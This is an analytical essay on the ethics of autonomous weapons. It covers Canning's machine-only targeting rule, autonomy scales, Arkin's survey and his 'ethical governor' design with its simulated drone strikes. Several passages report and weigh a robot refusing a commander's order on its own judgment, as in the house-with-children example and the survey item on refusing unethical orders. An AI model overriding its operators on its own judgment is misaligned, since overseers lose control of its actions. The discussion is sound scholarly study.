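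The rule also brings back the problem Canning was trying to avoid, which is telling people apart. By his own chart, a robot may attack an object only if it is a military objective. An enemy soldier's rifle is one but a farmer's shotgun is not, so the robot has to work out who the man is before shooting at his gun. Sharkey doubted that robots could even recognise weapons reliably, and gave the example of a child pointing an ice-cream cone at a patrol robot. Lin and his co-authors concluded that Canning had postponed the problem but added a layer of protection. That seems fair, since the warning gives the deserter a chance that a plain automatic gun would not.

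The law did not require attackers to distinguish between the gunman and the gun. Canning quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who said that in many situations an attacker could target either one and "legally there's no difference". The rule would be a voluntary restriction that the armed forces could drop.

### Limits by place, time and type of target

Another approach is to let the robot fire by itself, but only where it is unlikely to meet anyone it shouldn't shoot. Lin and colleagues discussed a suggestion, which they credited to Sharkey, that armies use combat robots only in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled. They thought armed robot sentries might also guard a closed perimeter, provided everyone knew trespassers would count as enemies and barriers kept children from wandering in. They compared the remaining danger to that of guard dogs.

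Time limits work in a similar way. A commander might allow automatic fire only during a curfew, with the permission ending at dawn. In his slides, Canning blames the harm from anti-personnel landmines on their staying lethal for decades, which supports a time limit better than it supports his own rule. Limits on the type of target work when the target gives off a unique signal, as a submarine or a missile may, but soldiers give off no such signal. Sharkey pointed out that the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, so programmers cannot get a usable definition from the law either.

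Samsung's engineers programmed South Korea's SGR-A1 to identify any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy, according to Velez-Green. He defended the choice on the grounds that there were no civilians there, but a South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong, is inside the zone. He also wrote that most North Korean refugees leave through China, so a few may still try to walk south.

With a fence, warning signs and a curfew, the sentry in the example would shoot the man for being in the strip at night. That would be the right decision if he were a soldier. If he were a deserter, the sentry would probably kill him unless he surrendered in a way that the software recognised, and a rifle slung over his shoulder and one hand in the air might not qualify. It would also kill him if he were a farmer who had followed a stray cow through a gap in the fence. Crossing a line does not make a civilian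 a combatant, and a robot that treats everyone inside the strip as an enemy reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The fence and signs can make such cases rare, but they are the only protection civilians have, because the robot does not try to tell one man from another.

### Scales of autonomy

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had drawn up a scale of ten levels of automation in 1978. They were studying remote-controlled undersea machines, not weapons. Applied to the sentry, the scale in its most familiar form looks roughly like this:

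| Level | What the sentry's computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the soldier does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options, such as waiting, warning or firing |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Fires if the soldier approves |
| 6 | Fires unless the soldier vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Fires, then informs the soldier |
| 8 | Fires, and informs the soldier only if asked |
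| 9 | Fires, and informs the soldier only if the computer judges it necessary |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the soldier |

A scale limits autonomy only once someone sets a maximum. An army could cap its sentries at level 5, or let commanders raise the level during an attack and lower it afterwards. Canning wanted this kind of control, a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy, to switch between his two modes. Lin and his co-authors expected armies to give robots more autonomy gradually, as confidence in them grew.

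The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to the man at the border, because it changes what happens if the soldier does nothing. If the soldier has left the room or lost the connection, a level 5 robot does not shoot because no one has approved the shot, but a level 6 robot shoots the man because no one has vetoed it. Level 6 also does not specify how long the soldier has to respond. The limit could be thirty seconds, which might be enough to see that the man is limping along behind a cow, or half a second, which is too short.

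Also, none of the ten levels lets the machine stop the human. Lin and colleagues imagined a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents when the robot's sensors have detected many children inside. A robot that refused would limit the commander's authority without taking over the decision to kill. Ronald Arkin was designing software for this kind of refusal at the time.

### Refusing to build them

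*No Evil Robots*, a web page on the computing science site of Simon Fraser University in Canada, asked the people who would have to write the software to "just say no" to robot weapons and violent robot competitions. Someone who kills is normally individually responsible for it, even in combat, but the page argued that autonomous weapons "decouple the killer from the killed". The person who deploys one runs less risk and may feel less responsible, so armies may use force more often.

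The appeal depended on researchers still having work to withhold. According to the page, autonomous killer robots did not yet exist because sensing and control were not reliable enough, though many of the remaining problems looked solvable in the medium term. If enough researchers had refused to work on those problems, the border sentry would have no automatic mode. A soldier would have to look at the farmer, decide whether to shoot him, and answer for it if he did.

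Refusing weapons work has the same weakness as an engineer's oath, because civilian research can end up in weapons. Teams from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won the driverless-vehicle races that the Pentagon's research agency held in 2005 and 2007. Their cars were not military, but Lin and his co-authors had no doubt that the lessons would be used in army robots. A researcher who refused all weapons work could have helped build one of those cars. The MARCbot, similarly, was a bomb-inspection robot until soldiers put mines on it.

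Lin and colleagues also argued that a country that stopped developing armed robots while others continued would mostly put itself at a disadvantage. An individual researcher may still not want to contribute to the killing, but a farmer who encounters a robot sentry is no safer if another laboratory built it.

### How much risk is acceptable

In a report funded by the Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney gave a framework for deciding when the risk from an autonomous robot is acceptable, rather than choosing one of these limits. Under the framework, the decision depends on whether the people at risk have consented, whether they know what the risk is, who they are, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is.

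The paper quickly set aside the first two considerations. It argued that the commander who sends out the robot accepts the risk and bears the responsibility, because the robot is a tool whose basic goals he can rely on not to change. The farmer has not consented to anything, but the paper held that the laws of war give civilians no right to know what risks they face. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion about perimeters, which was acceptable only if everyone knew that trespassers would count as enemies.

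They put most weight on the people affected. They wrote that until robots posed no more danger to civilians than human soldiers did, there would be "serious moral qualms" about using them. To judge the danger, they favoured objective evidence over soldiers' personal opinions and the views of a "reasonable person". But the best evidence about a new weapon's mistakes comes from using it, so somebody may have to die before anyone knows how dangerous it is. They called this the first-generation problem. A supervisor's off switch does not solve it, because the supervisor will use it only after something has gone wrong.

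They proposed long and realistic testing, first in places without people and then in stages, with contact with civilians only at the end. They would allow deployment once the tests indicated that the robot's mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's. They did not think the dangers were close enough to justify a moratorium on research. They expected keeping a person in the loop would soon "seriously degrade battle efficiency", so under their proposal a good test record could eventually replace human approval.

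A few pages later, the authors weakened this answer by conceding that a battlefield differs from any test site, that a robot's program may run to millions of lines, and that users routinely find errors in software after its release. They expected armed robots to be used later to guard buildings and control crowds at home, where they thought killing a child by mistake would cause a greater outcry than a similar death in a distant war.

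The standard also needs two figures that they did not supply, how often the robot shoots the wrong person and how often soldiers do. Even with both, an average can hide a pattern. A sentry might make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still shoot nearly every farmer who does not understand its warning. Tests in an empty field would not reveal this, and tests with actors would reveal it only if an actor played such a farmer.

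## 2006 to 2008: Arkin's argument that robots could fight more lawfully than people, and his survey

Lin, Bekey and Abney would have let armies deploy a robot once it made no more mistakes than a typical soldier, but they gave no figures for how often soldiers make mistakes. Ronald Arkin collected some and used them to argue that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than people do, which would be a reason to delegate at least some decisions about lethal force to them.

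### How Arkin came to the subject

In an interview published in January 2008, Arkin described his turn to ethics to Jeff Ubois, a blogger for the Giannino Bassetti Foundation in Italy. He had by then worked in robotics for nearly 25 years, with considerable funding from the US Department of Defense. His influences included the 2004 Sanremo symposium and a video of an Apache helicopter attacking people who seemed to be planting roadside bombs. Arkin thought the crew was right to kill the first two. The treatment of a third, on a superior officer's command, seemed to him close to violating the Geneva Conventions, and he mentioned the rules on the wounded. No robot was involved in the attack, though Arkin thought one could have been.

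The video is an odd starting point for Arkin's later argument. He estimated that the helicopter was a mile or two from its targets, so the crew probably did not act out of fear for their lives, and their superiors made the decision. A robot that simply obeyed orders would have done the same.

Arkin also sat on a panel that set directions for the army's robotics research. When he raised ethics there, the army encouraged him to submit a proposal. In 2006 the Army Research Office awarded him $290,000 over three years, according to an interview in the October 2007 issue of *Military History*, available on HistoryNet. The award was tiny beside the army's $127 billion Future Combat Systems programme, which included research on combat robots. Arkin's funding paid for a survey of opinion and for work on an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep a robot's fire within the laws of war.

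Arkin could have refused military money, as some roboticists did. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Texas, a Quaker, had never taken any, and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had attacked colleagues for taking it. Arkin told Ubois that he admired Wiener's stance but thought it had achieved little. The defence industry had carried on, and for years afterwards, as Arkin understood it, researchers could not use the word "cybernetics" in a funding proposal. He wanted to "put a rudder into the ship" instead, by working with officers and military lawyers who, in his experience, wanted to do the right thing. The army listened to him as a result, but it was also paying for research on whether its own future weapons could be ethical. Arkin did only unclassified work, so critics could at least read it.

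He also narrowed his question. In 2006 he had asked about both lethal force and crowd control, but he told Ubois that he was sticking to international warfare for the time being because "the law is clear" there. He said the hard part, for a robot or a person, was understanding the situation well enough to apply the law. His argument therefore leaves out policing, where the rules depend much more on judging what someone is about to do.

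### The argument in steps

Arkin set out his case at length in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article that he drew mainly from his book of the year before. It amounts to this:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers commit war crimes, even when they have had training in the rules.
3. Some of the causes are human traits that a robot need not have: fear, anger, the urge to protect oneself, and the tendency to read events to fit one's expectations.
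4. Robots may come to sense more than soldiers can, and to combine information from more sources before firing.
5. Engineers can turn the laws of war into software that reliably controls when a robot fires.
6. Autonomous robots could therefore break the laws of war less often than soldiers do in the same circumstances.
7. That would save civilian lives, so researchers should try to build such robots.

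Only the claim about soldiers' war crimes could be checked at the time. Arkin was forecasting what armies would buy, how well sensors would work and whether the software was possible. His argument fails without the software, but he listed it among the "daunting problems" at the end of the article rather than as a premise. The claim about human traits is partly about design, since nobody has to build fear into a robot, and partly an empirical claim that fear and anger are what lead soldiers to kill unlawfully.

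The last step also needs a value judgment. Someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill a person could accept every earlier step and still refuse to build the robot.

Arkin's first reason was that a robot does not need to protect itself. If a car drives towards a checkpoint and ignores signals to stop, the driver may be a suicide bomber or may not have seen the signals. A soldier has to decide before the car is close enough to kill him. A robot can let it come closer, and if there is a bomb, the army loses a machine. But this works only if no soldiers are near the robot, and a soldier operating the robot from a safe distance could wait just as long. The advantage therefore comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, and an army could have it without delegating the decision to fire.

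Anger and expectation can still affect a remote operator. Arkin's example of expectation is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One explanation is "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress accept new information only if it fits what they already believe. Arkin argued that a robot need not make this mistake. But it could make others, and if the fault were in its software, every robot of that model would probably share it.

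He also expected better sensors, including radar that sees through walls, and faster use of data from elsewhere on the battlefield. These would help a robot find people, but Arkin listed deciding whether someone is a combatant among the unsolved problems. His final reason, which also applies to unarmed robots, was that a robot working alongside soldiers could watch for violations and report them, and that this might discourage people from committing them.

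### The evidence about soldiers

Arkin's main evidence came from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a report that the American-led command in Iraq had requested. Arkin quoted these findings about soldiers and marines there, among others:

- About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, meaning that they had damaged property or hit or kicked someone when it was not necessary.
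- Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.
- 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.
- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents.
- Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.
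- 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, although they had received training.

The report also supports Arkin's view of the causes. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a team member committed more violations.

Most of these figures measure attitudes, and the mistreatment that 10% admitted to consisted of kicks and broken property. Software that stops a robot from firing unlawfully would prevent none of that. The true rate of misconduct may well be higher, since people have reasons not to confess, but the figures Arkin quoted do not measure how often troops killed someone unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on.

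He cited a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans that comes closer. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. But these figures count witnesses together with perpetrators, so a single massacre could add a hundred witnesses to the total.

Arkin also cited interviews with 400 American infantrymen from the Second World War, only 15% of whom had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed the 15% figure. Arkin used it to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but it also complicates his case for robots. If it is even roughly right, many people survived because soldiers were reluctant to shoot, and a robot would have no such reluctance unless someone programmed it in.

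Arkin also listed explanations that other writers had given for war crimes. Several are human failings, such as revenge, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing. But an enemy that nobody can clearly identify, ambiguous orders, and pressure from above for a high body count would remain if robots did the fighting. His list of reasons why armies kill civilians also includes ethnic cleansing and collective punishment. He wrote that these ways of thinking are "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts", which is true, but a leader who wants to punish a village could still do it with robots that follow orders.

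Ubois raised a version of this worry, asking Arkin what would stop people from switching off the ethical limits. Arkin replied that a commander can already order troops to do something unethical. He added that if someone deliberately removed the limits and sent the robot out, responsibility for the war crime would at least be clear. That clarity would help a court prosecute the crime afterwards more than it would help the victims.

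### Arkin's own qualifications

Arkin claimed less than his critics sometimes supposed. He told Ubois that robots could do better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and that recent reports from Iraq had made this "a relatively low bar". He expected robots to work alongside soldiers, not to replace them all. In *Military History*, as recorded on HistoryNet, he said he believed robots could eventually show better ethical judgment than people, but added, "I'm not talking 2008". He worried about the rush to deploy robots because the basic science was not ready.

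Arkin's confidence in the idea varied a little. A publisher's page for his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, quotes him telling The New York Times in November 2008 that the idea was his "research hypothesis". In a 2010 article he was "convinced" that robots could do better, but the article also says it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

Arkin did not advocate robot weapons as such. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) reproduces the end of a technical report in which he hoped that nobody would ever need them. He told Ubois that a treaty might conceivably ban autonomous robots from the battlefield, as treaties had banned blinding lasers and dumdum bullets, and that he was "not averse to that". But he didn't expect a ban soon, and he did not want to do nothing in the meantime.

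This is in tension with his first premise. If a treaty could keep autonomous robots off the battlefield, they are not inevitable, and Arkin himself called them only "almost inevitable". The weaker premise that armies will probably build these weapons is enough to justify working on safeguards, but it doesn't show that opposing the weapons is futile.

### What 430 people said in 2007

The other half of the army grant paid for a survey. In a paper on the roboticists who took part, Moshkina and Arkin wrote that it was, to their knowledge, the first formal survey of its kind. It compared a human soldier, a robot acting as an extension of the soldier, and an autonomous robot. It also compared four groups: robotics researchers, policymakers, people with military experience, and the general public.

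For the survey reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin advertised to roboticists through professional newsletters and conferences, and to everyone else through online discussion groups, Arkin's talks and articles in magazines such as The Economist and Der Spiegel. They also emailed 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. When the survey closed in October 2007, 517 people had responded, 430 of them with answers complete enough to use. Of these 430, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some people belonging to more than one group. The remaining 116 counted as the general public.

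The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed or strongly agreed that each role was acceptable.

| Role | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentry | 88% | 87% | 73% |
| Hostage rescue | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Prison guard | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |

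The gap between the two robot columns best measures what respondents thought about delegation, because the columns differ mainly in who has authority over the robot's actions. Acceptance was 8 points lower for a reconnaissance robot when it had that authority itself, and 24 points lower for a crowd-control robot. Respondents were even less willing to accept an autonomous robot for crowd control than for direct combat. Moshkina and Arkin suggested that people object to robots where they expect force against non-combatants. The high figure for sentries may partly reflect the question's wording, "sentry/perimeter surveillance", which does not suggest that the robot carries a machine gun.

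Policymakers were the most willing to accept autonomous robots in these roles, at 62% on average, and the general public the least, at 43%.

Respondents also answered questions about whether it was acceptable to take human life in open warfare and in covert operations. Average support for the autonomous robot was 33% on these questions, compared with 51% across the roles above, and 56% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Support for human soldiers also fell, from 85% to 68%.

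Both sets of questions assumed that the autonomous robot would fight lawfully, which Arkin was trying to prove was possible. In the role questions, it would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier, and in the questions about killing, it would act consistently with the laws of war. Many respondents still rejected it. They also had doubts about the assumption: 67% saw a significant risk to civilian lives as a concern about military robots, while 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit. Two-thirds wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, so a robot that was only as ethical as a soldier would not have satisfied them.

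Of the respondents, 59% agreed that a robot could refuse an unethical order from a human, and 25% disagreed. Policymakers seem to have been warier, with only 49% in favour. Moshkina and Arkin inferred that people considered ethical behaviour more important than human control. That reads too much into the answers, because the question assumed the order was unethical. A robot would have to judge that for itself, and it might refuse a lawful order to protect someone.

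Arkin also asked respondents who would be responsible for a lethal mistake. When a soldier controlled the robot, 89% held the soldier significantly responsible, and 40% the robot's designer. When the robot was autonomous, 77% held senior military authorities significantly responsible, and 71% the designer. The robot itself came last at 41%, but even that is hard to reconcile with Arkin's view that a machine is not a moral agent.

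Some survey answers bear on points that Arkin had treated briefly. He counted the absence of anger as an advantage, and hardly any respondents wanted an angry robot, but 59% thought sympathy might make a military robot better. 69% expected robots to make wars easier to start. Arkin's argument concerns conduct once a war has begun, so robots could obey the law more often than soldiers in every battle and still cause more civilian deaths if they led to more wars. He told Ubois that precision weapons already had this effect. He also passed on a BBC interviewer's suggestion that video from the robots might put the public off war.

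### Who answered, and who did not

All the respondents, including the roboticists, had chosen to take part. Moshkina and Arkin reported that 89% were men, 55% had grown up in the United States and 86% had a positive attitude towards robots. They acknowledged that the sample did not represent the population, and ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom they had reached more widely.

Of the 87 incomplete responses to the survey, 43% ended where the questions about roles and killing began. Moshkina and Arkin thought discomfort with the subject was the likely reason. If so, the survey lost some of the strongest opponents, and its figures overstate support.

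The comparisons between soldier and robot are more trustworthy than the percentages, because the same people rated the soldier and both kinds of robot. Half of them saw the questions in reverse order, and the order made no significant difference among the roboticists. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people who accept armed robots become less accepting as control moves to the machine, but it does not reliably show how many people accept them.

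### Later surveys and the effect of wording

Later researchers had better samples, but got different answers depending on what they asked. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American experiment from 2015. Support for autonomous weapons was 41% when the researchers presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they presented them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. In another 2015 survey, by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71% of respondents preferred their own country to use remotely operated weapons over autonomous ones.

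In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 American adults for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the closest test of Arkin's argument. Respondents read about a United Nations force that had found a suspected insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. The force's commander could send either a drone whose pilot chose the target or one whose computer program chose it. Respondents had to pick one, even if they would have preferred neither.

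Among respondents given no information about accuracy, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were about twice as high among those told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Among those told that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, the odds were ten times those of the equal-accuracy group. These ratios imply that support rose from 7% to about 13% and then to roughly 60%. Making the autonomous drone's advantage much larger did not significantly increase support further.

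Many Americans would apparently accept Arkin's conclusion if they believed his premises, but by default they don't. In a separate survey of 300 people, Rosendorf and colleagues found that respondents put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Participants in the experiment were simply told which drone was more accurate, but a real army would have to persuade people. A large minority still wanted the pilot even when he was more likely to kill civilians, so accuracy is not their only concern.

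Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference, even though most people in another of the team's surveys thought it was harder to hold anyone accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes.

Rivalry between countries can also change the answer. In a Gallup poll that Axios reported in September 2025, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 53% were in favour and 32% against when the question supposed that other countries had developed such weapons first, although this would not change the weapons or how many civilians they might kill.

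The widest recent comparison is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". In every country, they gave the lowest score to a system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. The wording probably raised the scores, since it called the machine a "defense system", named only enemy units as targets and did not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expected stronger objections to an offensive weapon.

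Two American polls from early 2026 look more hostile, though they came during a dispute over limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its systems. In February, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured only researching them. Gallup's question lacked this middle option, which probably drew people from both sides.

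In March 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, reported 66% support for safeguards against autonomous weapons in its *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline*. The question also asked about domestic mass surveillance, so a person who cared only about surveillance would have said yes too. Rocco's press release for the group, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that 75% wanted "meaningful human judgment" in decisions about lethal force, rather than leaving them entirely to AI. Arkin could have agreed with that, since he thought a commander who assigns the robot's mission is still in the loop.

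All these later questions concern war. Arkin also asked in 2006 whether to let a robot decide to use force on a crowd, and the 30% figure from his survey, whose respondents mostly liked robots, is still the most direct answer.

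## 2007 to 2009: Arkin's design for a robot that withholds unlawful fire

Arkin's survey asked people to assume that an autonomous robot would obey the laws of war. The rest of his army grant paid for an attempt to write software that would make a robot do so. The project was small. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army Research Office, Arkin (2009) lists a tenth of his own time, half the time of three graduate students and a little over a third of an undergraduate's. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the plan was to conduct a survey in the first year, produce a design in the second and have a working proof of concept in the third.

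Arkin published the design in 2007 as a 117-page technical report. In its conclusion, which Schneier reproduces, he described the work as first steps that were "very preliminary and subject to major revision". That September he gave a talk on the design at the navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, where John Canning was promoting his rule that machines should target only other machines. Arkin wanted to program robots to determine which people they may kill, a decision Canning wanted to keep from them.

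The design has four components. Before a mission, the responsibility advisor shows the operator what the robot will be allowed to do and requires the operator to accept responsibility for it. During the mission, ethical behavioural control limits which attacks the robot's software proposes, and the ethical governor checks each proposed attack just before the robot carries it out. Afterwards, the ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot if an attack did more harm than expected.

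### The formal picture

The robot Arkin had in mind runs several small programs called behaviours. Each takes a stimulus, something the sensors have detected, and produces a response, such as turning left or firing. The robot combines these responses into one overall response, which Arkin wrote as ρ. He wrote the set of all possible responses as P, so ρ is a member of P (ρ ∈ P).

Some members of P are lethal, and Arkin divided these into an ethical set and an unethical set. He required that the robot never carry out a response from the unethical set (ρ ∉ P(unethical)). The governor enforces this by checking each proposed lethal response, ρ(ij), where i numbers the situation and j the response. If the response is in the ethical set, it goes ahead unchanged. If not, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, and the robot does not fire. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*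 (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) also allows the governor to substitute a different, permissible response.

In Arkin's design, a lethal response counts as ethical if it satisfies a set of constraints, C, which programmers derive from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The constraints do not cover whether the robot's side is justified in fighting.

There are two kinds of constraints. A forbidding constraint describes when the robot must not fire and can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. An obliging constraint describes when the robot must fire and comes only from the rules of engagement.

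The sensors have to supply two more things for each possible target: a class, p, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, somebody sets the minimum certainty, τ, that the robot needs. The robot may then fire only if all of these are true:

- λ is at least as high as τ.
- No forbidding constraint applies.
- At least one obliging constraint applies.
- The robot can find a way of attacking that keeps the expected harm to civilians within a limit set for that target.

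A single prohibition blocks an attack, however many obligations favour it. A robot with no constraint obliging it to attack would never fire. This is stricter than the law, under which soldiers may attack enemy combatants without a specific order. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate for a robot. Requiring an obligation means someone must write down in advance which targets the robot should attack, which makes it easier to work out later who was responsible.

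The drawback is that the robot has to fire whenever the conditions hold, unless its operator stops it. A soldier who comes across a sleeping enemy may decide to leave him alone, but the robot has no rule that would let it do the same.

### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a record with seven fields. The example in the right-hand column is one that Arkin's group used in its simulations.

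| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether it applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for human readers | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The rule in words | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
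| Classification | The legal principle involved, used to sort the constraints | None given |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions let the operator find out why the robot did or did not fire, but they have no effect on its decision. That depends on the logical form. If the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark, both halves of the condition are true and the robot is forbidden to attack.

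Arkin told Robohub that most of this work rested on a fairly simple form of logic, and that it "doesn't have to be deep" because so much is already explicit. But even this constraint does not match the law it came from, because the software protects an area around the building rather than the building itself. The law also withdraws protection in some circumstances if the enemy uses the building for military purposes. The logical form has no such exception, so the robot would hold back more often than a soldier has to. A programmer or officer also has to choose a distance in metres for "near", because the law does not provide one.

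The robot stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. It stores constraints for a particular mission in short-term memory.

### The ethical governor

The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits, and described it as largely a "bolt-on" component, so engineers could in principle add it to a robot whose other software knows nothing about the laws of war. It works through these steps:

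1. It takes in the proposed attack, the sensor data, the mission's boundaries and any intelligence from the military network. From these it produces short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks), and places them in a shared memory called a blackboard. It repeats this every time the control software proposes a response.
2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot may not attack, but it could move to get a better view.
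3. It tests the active prohibitions. If any applies, it blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it changes the person's status to non-combatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, the robot does not fire and continues its mission.
5. It searches for a weapon and an aiming point that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of harm to civilians.
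6. It lets the attack go ahead, in the form it has chosen, or blocks it. If it blocks the attack because of a constraint, it reports which one to the robot's planning software, so that the robot or its commander can try something else.

Arkin's group tested a prototype in 2009 using MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. The simulated robot was a drone flying a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It was permitted to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. One zone contained a cemetery, and the other an apartment building and a hospital. To test the governor, the group programmed the drone to attack every enemy target it identified.

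In the first of two published scenarios, the drone finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral, and its control software proposes an attack. The governor places four statements on the blackboard: the target is inside the kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is a group of fighters, and it is near a cultural landmark. The software classifies a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the cultural prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. It does not need to evaluate the obligations or the possible harm to civilians.

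Arkin and colleagues based this scenario on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The software therefore reproduced a decision people had already made, which was a sensible first test but could not show that a robot would behave better than they did.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In the second scenario the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and one obligation applies: "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore goes on to the search in step 5. It has figures for each weapon, which the group made up for the demonstration:

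| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Range of harm to civilians | Range of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The governor begins with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, and tries different points where the drone could release it. It rejects one point because the bomb would damage the hospital. For each point that breaks no prohibition, it estimates the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with the number of casualties, and keeps the point with the lowest total.

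It then compares that total with a limit that depends on the target's importance, or "military necessity", rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 the robot may cause no collateral damage. Level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. If the total exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If every weapon would exceed the limit, the robot does not fire.

The convoy is a level 2 target. The governor finds a release point that spares the hospital and the apartment building, though the bomb may kill people in the taxi. It counts this as low damage and lets the drone drop the bomb.

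Arkin and colleagues wanted this search to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as well as to avoid intending them. They expected the robot to evaluate more options than a typical soldier would. It probably would try more release points, but the published algorithm stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, without checking whether a smaller one would have spared the taxi.

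A Hellfire missile harms civilians only within 20 feet, so it might well have spared the taxi. Each missile has a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, so all four would have a 59% chance if the shots were independent. A commander might or might not accept those odds to save the people in the taxi. The algorithm doesn't compare the two options, because the GBU-12 has already passed its checks.

The bomb can leave the apartment building undamaged and still harm the people in it. By the group's figures, it harms civilians at up to four times the distance at which it damages buildings.

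The algorithm also counts combatants among the casualties, though they don't count in the legal test of proportionality. The steps published in 2009 went straight from the search to firing and had no line for a failed search, although the accompanying text made clear that the governor would then block the attack. Arkin and colleagues added the missing line in their later version.

### Ethical behavioural control

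The simulated drone tried to attack every enemy it identified, so all restraint had to come from the governor. Ethical behavioural control would apply the constraints earlier, inside the individual behaviours. Each behaviour would receive a stimulus, such as a convoy on a road, together with the constraints that bear on it, and could propose a lethal response only if that response satisfied them. The proposed response should therefore already be lawful when it reaches the governor.

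The governor would still be useful, because responses that are lawful separately may be unlawful in combination. One behaviour might choose a safe moment to release a bomb while another turns the aircraft towards a village. However, the two checks are not fully independent, because both rely on the same sensors. If the sensors mistake a school bus for a military truck, an attack on the bus will probably pass both checks.

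The published scenarios did not test this component. Arkin's group expected that a robot in real use would have it.

### The ethical adaptor

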